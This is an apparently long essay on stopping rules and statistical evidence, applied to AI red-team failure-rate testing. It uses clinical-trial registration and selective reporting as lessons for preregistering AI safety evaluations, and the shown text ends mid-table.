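The standard example has twelve trials, with nine successes and three failures, and tests the hypothesis that success and failure are equally likely. Fletcher (2019), in *Stopping rules as experimental design*, tells it about catching fruit flies with white or red eyes. If the researcher planned to catch twelve flies, the p-value is the probability of nine or more white-eyed flies in twelve:

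299/4,096 = 0.073.

If the researcher planned to continue until the third red-eyed fly, it is the probability that this takes at least twelve catches, which means that the first eleven include at most two red-eyed flies:

67/2,048 = 0.033.

At the usual 5% level, the second researcher rejects the hypothesis and the first does not, although both caught the same flies.

The red team recorded three failures in 700 attempts, the third on the last attempt, and the p-value for this record also depends on the stopping rule. If the team planned 700 attempts, the p-value for the hypothesis that the system fails on 1% of prompts is 0.081, the probability of three or fewer failures in 700. If the team planned to stop at the third failure, the p-value is 0.029, the probability of two or fewer failures in the first 699. Only the second plan would let the team report, at the 5% level, that the failure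 rate is below 1%.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the results that actually occurred. If θ is the chance of a success, the likelihoods for the twelve trials under the two plans are

220 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3 and 55 × θ^9 × (1 − θ)^3.

The numbers in front count the possible orders of the results. There are fewer under the second plan because the last result has to be a failure. Neither number involves θ, so each cancels when we divide the probability of the results at one value of θ by their probability at another. The red team's results are therefore 4.2 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1% under either plan.

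According to the likelihood principle, two results with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about the unknown quantity. This implies the stopping rule principle, that the evidence from a completed experiment does not depend on the rule for ending the experiment. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*, applied this even to a researcher who collects data until meeting a criterion that is sure to be met eventually. P-values violate both principles because they depend on the probabilities of results that did not occur.

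The principle has an exception when the stop itself carries information that the recorded results don't. Edwards, Lindman and Savage imagined someone counting how often lions drank at a pool until lions chased the observer away. They said they could not think of a serious example, but one could arise in red teaming. If a provider closes the testers' account whenever its own monitors detect a successful attack, including attacks that the testers' grader missed, the closure is evidence that an attack succeeded.

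### The case for ignoring the plan

A Bayesian starts with a prior, which gives each possible failure rate a probability before the test. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior, the probabilities after the test. A constant factor in the likelihood cancels in the rescaling, so a stopping plan that changes only that factor doesn't affect the posterior, provided the prior doesn't depend on the plan. Edwards, Lindman and Savage welcomed the freedom this gives researchers to collect data until they have proved their point or run out of "time, money, or patience".

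Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, found it very strange that a frequentist could not analyse data without knowing the stopping rule. They imagined an experimenter who forgot to record the rule and then died. Two members of a red team could also plan to stop at different points, one after 700 attempts and the other at the third failure, and never discover that they disagreed. The system would have given the same answers whichever of them was in charge.

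The best-known version of this argument holds that the design of such an experiment is what the experimenter intended to do, and that this intention is "locked up inside his head". The statistician George Barnard put it to Savage in 1952. Savage repeated it at a 1959 meeting recorded in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), but added that he had never been comfortable with the argument and was not advancing it himself.

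Richard Royall, a statistician who used likelihoods without priors, defended the principle by separating three questions: what to believe after seeing the data, what to do, and how to interpret the data as evidence for one hypothesis over another. He held that error rates bear on what to do and that the likelihood ratio alone measures the evidence. Mayo (2018), in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, a chapter of *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, discusses Royall's own hardest case. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. That result is 52 times as probable if the pack consists of 52 aces of diamonds as if it is normal, and any other card would have favoured a pack of 52 copies of itself just as strongly. Royall accepted that the card is evidence for the trick pack, and held that people remain unconvinced because they thought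 such packs very unlikely to begin with.

Fletcher rejects five arguments for the stopping rule principle that do not start from Bayesian premises. One is that a researcher's intentions are hidden. Fletcher replies that courts routinely establish intentions and that researchers publish theirs as part of an experiment's design. Another is that a dishonest researcher could report whichever stopping rule suits the result and never be caught. Fletcher replies that failed replications expose bad designs as well as fake data, and cites the physicist Joseph Weber, who lost credibility when other groups could not reproduce a claimed detection of gravitational waves. This reply is weaker for a safety evaluation if outsiders cannot access the model or the safeguards that the developer tested.

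Two of the arguments are practical. One is that nobody can list everything that might end an experiment, but Fletcher points out that researchers can safely ignore rare events unrelated to the results, such as a meteorite striking the laboratory. The other is that researchers would have to throw away data with an unknown stopping rule, but they can analyse the data under each plausible rule instead. The fifth argument, from the philosopher Jan Sprenger, shows that tests with a fixed significance level can lead to choices that are worse than an available alternative whatever the truth is. Fletcher traces the fault to the fixed level and shows that the same proof also counts against some rules that ignore stopping. These replies leave people who aren't already Bayesians with little reason to accept the principle, though they don't show that it is false.

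### Armitage's objection

At the 1959 meeting, Peter Armitage, an expert on sequential medical trials, agreed that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a flaw. If someone deliberately stops once the data have departed far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Repeated significance tests are certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually, and Armitage asked whether Bayesian methods were any safer.

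Bayesian analyses with a flat prior can be just as exposed to optional stopping. Suppose the red team treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable in advance and stops when the posterior probability of a rate below 1% reaches 95%. That happens after 298 attempts with no failures, 472 with one, 627 with two or 772 with three. Each total is one attempt fewer than an ordinary 95% bound requires. A Bayesian who watches the posterior therefore has the same 11% chance of passing, within about 770 attempts, a system that fails on exactly 1% of prompts, and is certain to pass it eventually if testing never has to end.

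Savage answered that nobody can be sure of sampling until the data justify an unjustifiable conclusion, any more than they can build a perpetual-motion machine. He described an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. A zealot who wants to show that the urn is mostly red draws balls, replacing each one, until the likelihood ratio in favour of that hypothesis exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by three and each black ball divides it by three, so the zealot needs three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that lead is 1/27. For any two hypotheses named in advance, the chance that the ratio ever favours the false one by a factor of c is at most 1/c. E-values rely on the same guarantee.

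Mayo calls this a "sleight of hand" because Armitage had not asked about a choice between two fixed hypotheses. The guarantee does weaken as hypotheses are added. Mayo cites a 1963 result by Kerridge for k hypotheses that start out equally probable. The chance that the true one ends with a posterior probability of 5% or less is at most

(k − 1) × 0.05/0.95,

which is about 5% for two hypotheses, 47% for ten and 100%, or no guarantee at all, for 20.

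But the charge is a little unfair, because the transcript shows that Savage went on to discuss a quantity that could take any value. He conceded that if the quantity is only very slightly negative, someone determined to keep sampling is almost sure to convince "you" that it is positive. He replied that "you" must have been confident beforehand that it was not so close to zero. The chance of being misled stays small when averaged over every value "you" considered possible.

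The red team's figures partly support Savage. A system that fails on 2% of prompts has only about a 0.3% chance of ever passing the flat-prior test. A pass is nearly certain only for systems at or very near the limit, where a mistake usually does the least harm. But a developer aiming for a limit of 1% may well produce such systems, which a flat prior treats as rare.

At the meeting, Barnard surprised Savage by withdrawing part of the argument Savage had learned from him. Barnard now thought that the stopping rule was irrelevant when choosing among definite hypotheses, but relevant when testing a single hypothesis with no specified alternative. He argued that if someone sets out to prove extrasensory perception and continues until the results reach a significance level of one in ten thousand, a critic should look at how long that took. Savage replied that the alternative was clear enough,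 since a person with such powers would score above chance. A claim that a failure rate is below 1% fits neither of Barnard's cases exactly, because it has a clear alternative (a rate of 1% or more), but both hypotheses cover a range of rates.

Mayo objects to the principle because a procedure bound to reach a favourable verdict fails the severity requirement. A sceptical prior cannot fix this. If two teams make the same claim, one after a fixed test and the other after testing until the results supported it, readers' priors for the claim are the same in both cases and cannot explain why the second team deserves less credit. Persistence is harmless in some searches, such as when someone tries keys until one fits a lock or a red team tries prompts until one reliably breaks the system.

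Berger and Wolpert thought that making error rates depend on what the researcher would have done after a different result led to absurdity, because an honest researcher who might have been tempted to continue, or might have won a grant to do so, would have to include those possibilities too. In *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs* (2025; QRPs are "questionable research practices"), Mayo answers that only the procedure actually followed counts. If a trial planned for 100 patients gives a p-value of 0.02, that figure stands, whatever the researcher might have done under pressure. This answer works well when there is a record of the plan. Without one, an outsider can't easily tell a plan to continue from a passing temptation, and the two lead to different p-values.

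In *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, Fletcher (2023) defends Armitage's objection against several replies, arguing that under the stopping rule principle, experiments of very different reliability count as equally good evidence. The error-statistical approach also has gaps. According to *Early stopping of RCTs*, its concept of severity gives little guidance on whether to end a clinical trial when early results are unfavourable, because the trend may reverse.

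### When Bayesian conclusions survive optional stopping

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is "no problem for Bayesians", and supported this with simulations. In each one, he drew a true effect from the prior, generated data, and stopped when the odds reached a set level or the data ran out. The resulting odds were calibrated, meaning that among simulated studies that ended with odds of about ten to one, the favoured hypothesis was true about ten times as often as the other.

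In a chapter of *Bayesian learning* (De Heide, 2021), De Heide and Peter Grünwald accept the mathematics but question what it means in practice. The result holds on average over effects drawn from the prior, but many researchers choose a prior because it is standard or easy to compute with, and don't believe that real effects follow it. When the chapter's simulations used one plausible fixed effect instead, the stated odds were only mildly wrong at a planned sample size but often far too high with optional stopping.

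Nobody believes a flat prior on the failure rate, which gives a 99% probability that a system fails on more than 1% of prompts and a 50% probability that it fails on more than half. Savage's defence of optional stopping assumed a reader who actually believes the prior, so it doesn't apply to a developer who took one from a software package.

Some standard priors even depend on the stopping rule, so Bayesians who use them need to know it. One is the Jeffreys prior, a common default for pass-or-fail data, which has one form if the number of trials is fixed and another if testing continues until a set number of failures. For the red team's three failures in 700, the posterior probability of a failure rate below 1% is 95.0% if the team planned 700 attempts and 97.1% if it planned to stop at the third failure. With a fixed number of trials, the prior also makes a rate within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about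 ten times as probable as a rate within 0.01 of a half. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who used this prior whether they would bet accordingly, and most said no.

The effect of optional stopping also depends on which hypothesis is tested. Suppose a Bayesian starts with even odds on a single value, such as a failure rate of exactly 1%, and rejects it only when the odds against it reach 20 to 1. They will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, however often they check the data. The flat-prior test lacks this protection because it only compares rates above 1% with rates below it. *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* (Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove, 2019) illustrates the difference with simulated data in which the true effect is zero. When the test is whether the effect is positive or negative, the result drifts at random, so a researcher can keep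 collecting data until it favours the answer they want. When zero is tested against some other value, the result increasingly favours zero, and a researcher hoping for the opposite will probably never get it. A red team can therefore protect itself by testing exactly 1% against a prior spread over lower rates, which amounts to dividing an e-value's stake among several bets.

Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian statistician, is relaxed about collecting data until a result appears, but he warns in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* that an analyst can ignore the stopping rule only if the statistical model allows for change over time. Red teams learn as they go, and developers sometimes change safeguards during testing. A team that stops on a good result may stop just before its attacks begin to work, and an analysis that assumes a constant failure rate will miss this. He adds that the stopping rule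 also matters when analysts check a statistical model by comparing the real data with simulated repetitions, because the repetitions have to stop in the same way.

Gelman attributes most of the remaining trouble to combining Bayesian inference with non-Bayesian decisions, such as acting whenever a 95% interval excludes zero. A Bayesian decision-maker would choose the action with the best expected outcome. When a reader constructed a set of gains and losses that would justify a fixed 95% threshold, Gelman replied that those gains and losses made no sense in terms of money, lives or quality of life. This reply weakens Armitage's objection when applied to red teaming, because a system that fails on 1.01% of prompts does barely more harm than one that fails on 0.99%. The reply is less useful to a regulator who has to enforce a fixed limit.

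### Can a Bayes factor include severity?

In 2023 Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers tried to give Bayesians their own version of severity. They used the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. On their account, there is evidence for a claim if the Bayes factor in its favour is high enough and misleading evidence for it would have been unlikely if its competitor were true. They also accepted that optional stopping leaves the Bayes factor unchanged and that the Bayesian assessment after the experiment is the same however severe the test was.

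Mayo replied in 2025 that these positions conflict. If the Bayes factor contains all the evidence once the data are in, then having evidence can't also require a low probability of misleading evidence. Royall avoided the conflict by using error probabilities only to plan experiments. Another option is to design experiments that can be expected to produce large Bayes factors. Either way, two tests with the same Bayes factor still count equally, even if one of them was almost bound to favour the claim. Mayo seems to be right about the logic, though this doesn't settle which notion of evidence is better.

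Mayo's other objection is that the claim and its competitor may both be false. Suppose that a system fails on 15 of 700 prompts. That result is more than 20 trillion times as probable at a failure rate of 1% as at 10%, so the Bayes factor overwhelmingly favours 1%. But the result is also about 31 times as probable at 2% as at 1%. A developer who reported only the first comparison would be citing enormous support for 1%, even though 2% fits the data better.

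In one of Mayo's examples, 100 measurements of water temperature average 152 degrees with a standard error of 1, and the question is whether the true mean is above 150. The claim that the mean exceeds 151 has a severity of 0.84, and the claim that it exceeds 153 has a severity of 0.16. Van Dongen and colleagues objected that these severities would be the same if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, which they thought should make a difference. Mayo answered that inferring a mean of at least 153 from an average of 152 would still be a mistake 84% of the time, and that a reading so far above 100 would be a reason to suspect the thermometer.

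Mayo recommends publishing a severity assessment alongside the Bayes factor, and notes that some regulators already simulate the false-positive rates of Bayesian trials. A red team could do the same by simulating its whole procedure, including the stopping rule, on systems that fail on 1%, 1.5% and 2% of prompts, and publishing how often each one passes. Strict Bayesians can ignore these figures, which are meant for other readers.

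### What each side would want published

The stopping rule principle applies only when every result is reported. It does not cover the team described earlier, which runs up to five batches of 100 prompts and reports only the first clean one. If the reported batch were the only one run, its 100 clean attempts would be 1.65 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. But a reader who knows how the team chose the batch has to compare the chances of getting at least one clean batch in five tries, which are 99% and 90%. The ratio falls to 1.10, so the report provides almost no evidence for the lower rate. Hiding failures changes the likelihood as well as the error rate, so a Bayesian has as much reason to object as Mayo does.

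If the developer publishes all the batches, a Bayesian can combine them and ignore the stopping rule, but an error statistician still has to take it into account.

| Reader | What the reader needs besides the complete results |
|---|---|
| Likelihoodist, or Bayesian with a prior they believe | Nothing about the stopping rule |
| Bayesian with a default prior | The prior, and the stopping rule if the prior depends on it |
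| Bayesian concerned about change over time | The order and dates of attempts, and any changes to the system or the attacks |
| Error statistician | The stopping rule, the number of looks at the results, and the false-pass probability calculated from them |

All of these readers need the raw counts. They can't apply their own priors if a developer publishes only a posterior probability, or work out the likelihood if it publishes only a p-value. Stating the stopping rule takes a sentence or two, and readers who consider it irrelevant can ignore it. A team that never settled on a rule can say so and give the p-value under each plausible one. For three failures in 700 attempts, those p-values are 0.081 and 0.029.

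## What registration and reporting rules achieved in medicine

Medicine has spent about 25 years trying to make researchers publish their plans in advance and their results in full. Its record is the best available evidence of what similar rules could do for AI safety evaluations. A clinical trial usually assigns patients at random to a drug or a comparison, such as a placebo, and measures how each group does. The sponsor, often the company that makes the drug, sees the results first. Without falsifying anything, it can leave a disappointing trial unpublished, or publish it and emphasise whichever measurement came out best.

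Several safeguards now exist, each aimed at a different way of selecting results.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | Hiding that a trial took place | Make anyone publish the results |
| Journal editors' rule of 2005 | Skipping registration | Reach sponsors who don't need a journal |
| US law of 2007 | Keeping the results private | Reach the many exempt studies |
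| Named primary outcome | Picking the best of many measurements | Stop a paper from emphasising a different one |
| Statistical analysis plan | Picking the best of several calculations | Help readers who can't see the plan |
| Independent monitoring board | Stopping when the results suit the sponsor | Control what the sponsor publishes |
| CONSORT reporting guideline | Writing a vague or incomplete report | Penalise authors who ignore it |

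### How the safeguards work

The United States opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members' journals would publish only trials registered in advance. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) report in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that registrations rose by 73% over five months of 2005.

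The 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the registry held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024. Most were exempt from the law, including phase 1 trials, which are usually a drug's first tests in people.

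A registry entry names the primary outcome but may say little about how researchers will calculate it. The statistical analysis plan specifies details such as which patients to include and how to handle dropouts. Turner and colleagues give the example of two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that found no significant benefit. The only published article combined the trials, handled dropouts with a method other than the primary one, and reported a significant result. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials using the primary method, the result was not significant.

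An independent data monitoring board can review a trial's results while it is running and recommend stopping it, often using group-sequential boundaries. The researchers usually don't see these results, so they can't choose to stop when the results suit them. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, criticises the unusual way an Alzheimer's prevention trial ended early and argues that this made its data on heart disease impossible to interpret reliably.

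CONSORT is a checklist of what a trial report should contain, with a diagram that accounts for patients at each stage. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* dates the first version to 1996, with updates in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest version, which has 30 items. It adds a section on open science, where authors should report where readers can find the registration, the protocol, the statistical analysis plan and the data.

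### What regulators saw and what journals printed

Outsiders can rarely count unpublished trials. Antidepressants are an exception, because a company seeking approval for a new drug must give the FDA the results of all its phase II and III trials. In 2008 Erick Turner's group compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the matching journal articles. *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises the counts.

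| FDA's verdict | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 94% of them apparently positive. The FDA considered 51% of all 74 positive. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs did beat placebo, but the journals exaggerated by about a third. (The 2022 follow-up counts 4 openly reported negative trials out of 37, apparently because the researchers reclassified one.)

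Some trials with unfavourable results were published as if they were positive. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 newer trials to the original 74. The FDA had judged 52 of these 105 trials negative or questionable. Companies left 27 of the 52 unpublished. Articles made another ten look positive by omitting or switching outcomes, and the abstracts of five more presented the drug as effective. A hurried reader would have recognised only the remaining ten as negative.

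Reporting then improved. For four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, Turner and colleagues found that articles plainly reported 7 of the 15 trials (47%) that the FDA did not consider positive, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Articles exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older ones. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but acknowledge that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have substantially improved reporting anyway.

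*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the 2007 law. Of the 29 earlier trials without a positive result, 17 were either unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation. The same was true of only one of the six later trials without a positive result, but six is too few to measure the improvement precisely.

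### Did registration reduce positive results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

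Preventing researchers from choosing among outcomes could produce a drop of that size. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the main result afterwards, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the earlier share.

As Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge, the comparison still can't show that registration caused the drop, because its effect can't be separated from those of other changes around 2000. They found little sign that the later trials tested treatments against stronger alternatives, since about the same share used a placebo (64%, against 60% before). But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running trials.

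More than half of the earlier trials on their list used a primary outcome such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can often change more easily than it can prevent deaths. Only four of the later trials did. This difference explains little of the drop, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

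The other check counts against registration as the main cause. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when the registry did not yet exist, so researchers can only have registered them partway through. Registration can't have shaped the original plans for those trials, though it may have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end.

### Switched outcomes and missing results

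A registry entry prevents outcome switching only if someone compares it with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which allows researchers to change outcomes if they disclose and explain the change.

The papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes that researchers had specified before their trials began. They also added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, an average of more than five per trial. Discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) broke the guideline. The team wrote to the journals about each of these trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter sent to them. The *New England Journal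 of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

The 87% includes trials that only omitted a minor secondary outcome, and the team did not judge whether the changes made treatments look better. Thirteen trials (19%) had a more serious failing: they left out a primary outcome. Goldacre and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research that included eight studies of the direction of the changes, which found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

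A trial's registry results can also differ from its journal article. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy for 74% of the phase III trials it examined, all published in prominent journals in 2016 and 2017.

The results of other trials stay undisclosed for years. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*, from December 2025, cites an earlier study in which 29.5% of trials had no disclosed results four years after completion. It adds that some researchers leave a finished trial marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results.

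Voluntary standards have achieved less than the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of the universities' overdue trials, 1,468 in all, had no summary results on the registry, though some results may have appeared in journals. The researchers counted only four of these trials as subject to the US law. The others fell short of World Health Organization recommendations, which nobody enforced. Even the law has been weakly enforced. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that more than $5 billion in accrued fines remained uncollected.

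### The missing heart attacks in VIGOR

Selective reporting can also hide harm. In the VIGOR trial, the drug company Merck compared its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck aimed to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach, and patients taking it had about half as many serious stomach problems. The researchers also recorded heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November 2000.

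Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, notes that the article gave the two risks in opposite directions. It reported the risk of stomach problems on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to rofecoxib. The relative risk for heart attacks was 0.2, so readers had to invert it to see that heart attacks were four or five times as common on rofecoxib. The article gave percentages of patients but no counts, and suggested that naproxen might protect the heart.

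It also left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib. In December 2005 the journal's editors published *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), which gave the figures with and without these heart attacks.

| Heart attacks | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
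| All patients, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Patients not needing aspirin for their hearts, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| Patients not needing aspirin for their hearts, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, Merck argued that the three heart attacks did not belong in the primary analysis because they came after a cutoff date set in advance. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, gave a fuller defence in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that the monitoring board had chosen the cutoff date for heart problems without telling the investigators, and that it fell about two weeks before the date for stomach problems. He argued that researchers decide when to stop before they start and don't change the rules later. He also said that investigators outside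 Merck learned of the extra heart attacks only six months after publication, and that in any case a fourfold risk and a fivefold risk are essentially the same.

Schnitzer is right that the three cases barely change the overall result. Patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks at about the same rate after the cutoff (3 in 383 patient-years) as before it (17 in 2,315), so the cutoff did not conceal a sudden rise. But the 383 patient-years imply that the two dates were at least a month apart, rather than two weeks. The missing cases also mattered more for patients who didn't need aspirin, because all three were in this group. Curfman and colleagues concluded that leaving them out had produced a misleading contrast between these patients and those at higher risk.

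A fixed cutoff is sound for the main analysis, but it still lets authors mention later events separately. A Merck memo from July 2000 showed that at least two of the authors knew about the three heart attacks more than four months before publication. The editors told Pharmaceutical Executive that authors may not include "only selected safety data". But the editors also handled the case poorly. They had known of the extra cases since 2001, when the FDA published fuller data, and Berman argues that a careful editor would have asked for the counts before publication.

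Even complete figures could not have shown which drug was responsible for the difference in heart attacks, because VIGOR had no placebo group. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about 80% of heart attacks, or as few as 40% at the lower end of the confidence interval. A placebo-controlled trial of rofecoxib for preventing bowel polyps answered the question in 2004, when it found significantly more cardiovascular problems on the drug. The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide.

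### Why trials treat harms differently

Researchers usually design a trial to test for a benefit and record harms alongside it. They often make little or no correction for the number of harms they examine, because a correction would make them miss more real harms.

VIGOR shows how correcting for multiple testing can hide a serious harm. The two groups had almost the same number of patient-years, so if the drugs were equally risky, each heart attack was equally likely to fall in either group. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 4, in either direction, is then 0.7%, and for 20 to 4 it is 0.15%. A Bonferroni correction for ten kinds of side effect would lower the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%, and 17 to 4 would no longer be significant. With 50 kinds, the threshold would be 0.1%, and neither split would be significant.

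Without a correction, though, some apparent harms will be due to chance. The EXCEL trial compared stents with bypass surgery for narrowing of the left main heart artery, and its researchers were criticised for not emphasising a difference in deaths that favoured surgery. EXCEL leadership (2020) replied that death was a secondary outcome, that the trial was too small to measure it reliably, and that the difference was statistically uncertain because it was not adjusted for multiple comparisons. They also cited combined data from four trials with 4,394 patients, which showed no difference in deaths after five years. The combined data are the better argument, because the lack of adjustment is a good reason to look for more evidence but not to dismiss the difference.

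Most trials are also too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a serious harm from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. A trial the size of VIGOR, with about 4,000 patients in each group, would have on average four cases in the control group and eight in the drug group, and the difference would be statistically significant only about 13% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take around 23,500 patients in each group. A result of "no significant difference" in a rare harm may therefore be very weak evidence that the drug is safe.

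Regulators therefore keep watching for harms after approval, partly by collecting reports from doctors and patients who suspect a drug has caused a problem. This worked badly for rofecoxib. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found that the World Health Organization's database received its first report linking the drug to a heart attack in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug went on sale. The reports crossed the study's warning threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Berman notes that doctors are less likely to suspect a drug when the harm is as common as a heart attack. Voluntary reports can reveal a strange new illness fairly quickly, but detecting a rise in a common one usually requires a comparison group.

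## Preregistering a safety evaluation

To preregister a safety evaluation, the tester records the test plan before anyone can know the results, usually in a repository that dates the plan and prevents later changes. The tester may still depart from the plan or try other things, but readers can see which results the tester had committed to and which came afterwards. The record of clinical trials suggests that a registered plan restrains researchers only if it is specific and somebody compares it with the report.

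### What the plan has to fix

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations in which registration comes after the design work and before the main data collection. By then the tester should know the evaluation's purpose, what it will measure and how to analyse the data. The table shows how an imaginary developer could preregister one refusal test.

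| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives harmful help on fewer than 1% of single-message requests of the kinds in the request pool |
| Primary outcome | Number of harmful answers to 860 requests |
| Pass threshold | Three or fewer |
| Model version | The release candidate, identified by a code computed from its files, with the version of each safeguard |
| Requests | A random draw from 5,000 separately written requests that the training team has not seen |
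| Configuration | Standard system prompt, temperature 1, no tools, one answer per request |
| Grader | A named model with fixed instructions flags answers, and two people check every flag |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 860 requests or at the fourth failure |
| Exclusions | None; if an answer is unreadable, repeat the request once, then count a failure |
| Secondary outcomes | Failure rates for each type of harm, with no pass or fail attached |
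| If the model fails | Delay release, change the safeguards, allow one repeat on 860 new requests, publish both results |

The sample size of 860 requests comes from the error rates the developer is willing to accept. With a perfect grader, three failures in 773 requests would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate below 1%. But if the grader caught only 90% of harmful answers when the developer checked it against human labels, a model that fails on 1% of requests would show failures on only 0.9%, and would pass a test of 773 requests 8.3% of the time. Increasing the sample to 860 brings the false-pass probability back to 5%.

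The developer also has to consider how often a good model would pass. A model that fails on 0.2% of requests passes this test 93% of the time. A shorter test that allowed no failures in 299 requests would have the same false-pass probability with a perfect grader, but the good model would pass it only 55% of the time. A developer who adopted the shorter test would be under pressure to find reasons to retest.

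Stopping at the fourth failure cannot cause a false pass, but repeating the test can. If the developer's changes do nothing, a model at the 1% limit has about a 10% probability of passing one of the two rounds. The plan therefore allows only one repeat. Stating the consequences of a fail also helps readers judge whether the test could have changed anything. METR's (2024) protocol for testing dangerous capabilities gives example recommendations for safeguards that depend on the score.

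### A model can be tested in secret first

When a company registers a drug trial, the data do not exist yet, and the company has to recruit patients to produce them. A released AI model, however, can answer 860 requests in minutes. A tester could try it in 20 configurations, choose the one with the fewest failures, and register that configuration the next morning. The date on the plan would be genuine, but the plan would not show that the tester chose the configuration before seeing the results.

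Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their procedure on current models and register it with a list of eligible future models. The researchers then run it on the first eligible model released. Because that model did not exist when they registered the procedure, they cannot have tuned the procedure to it. The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies, and the plan has to specify when to abandon a model that keeps producing unusable answers.

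The proposal is for researchers who use language models to label data and might adjust the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. Thomas and colleagues tested it on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate public chatbots, so Thomas and colleagues assumed that AI had written none of them. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer in about half the pairs.

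The researchers used 11 configurations and 20 models from four companies. Some configurations used a plain question, some added suggestive wording or worked examples, some changed the sampling settings, and three put ten items in each prompt. The researchers counted a manipulation as successful if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

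| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
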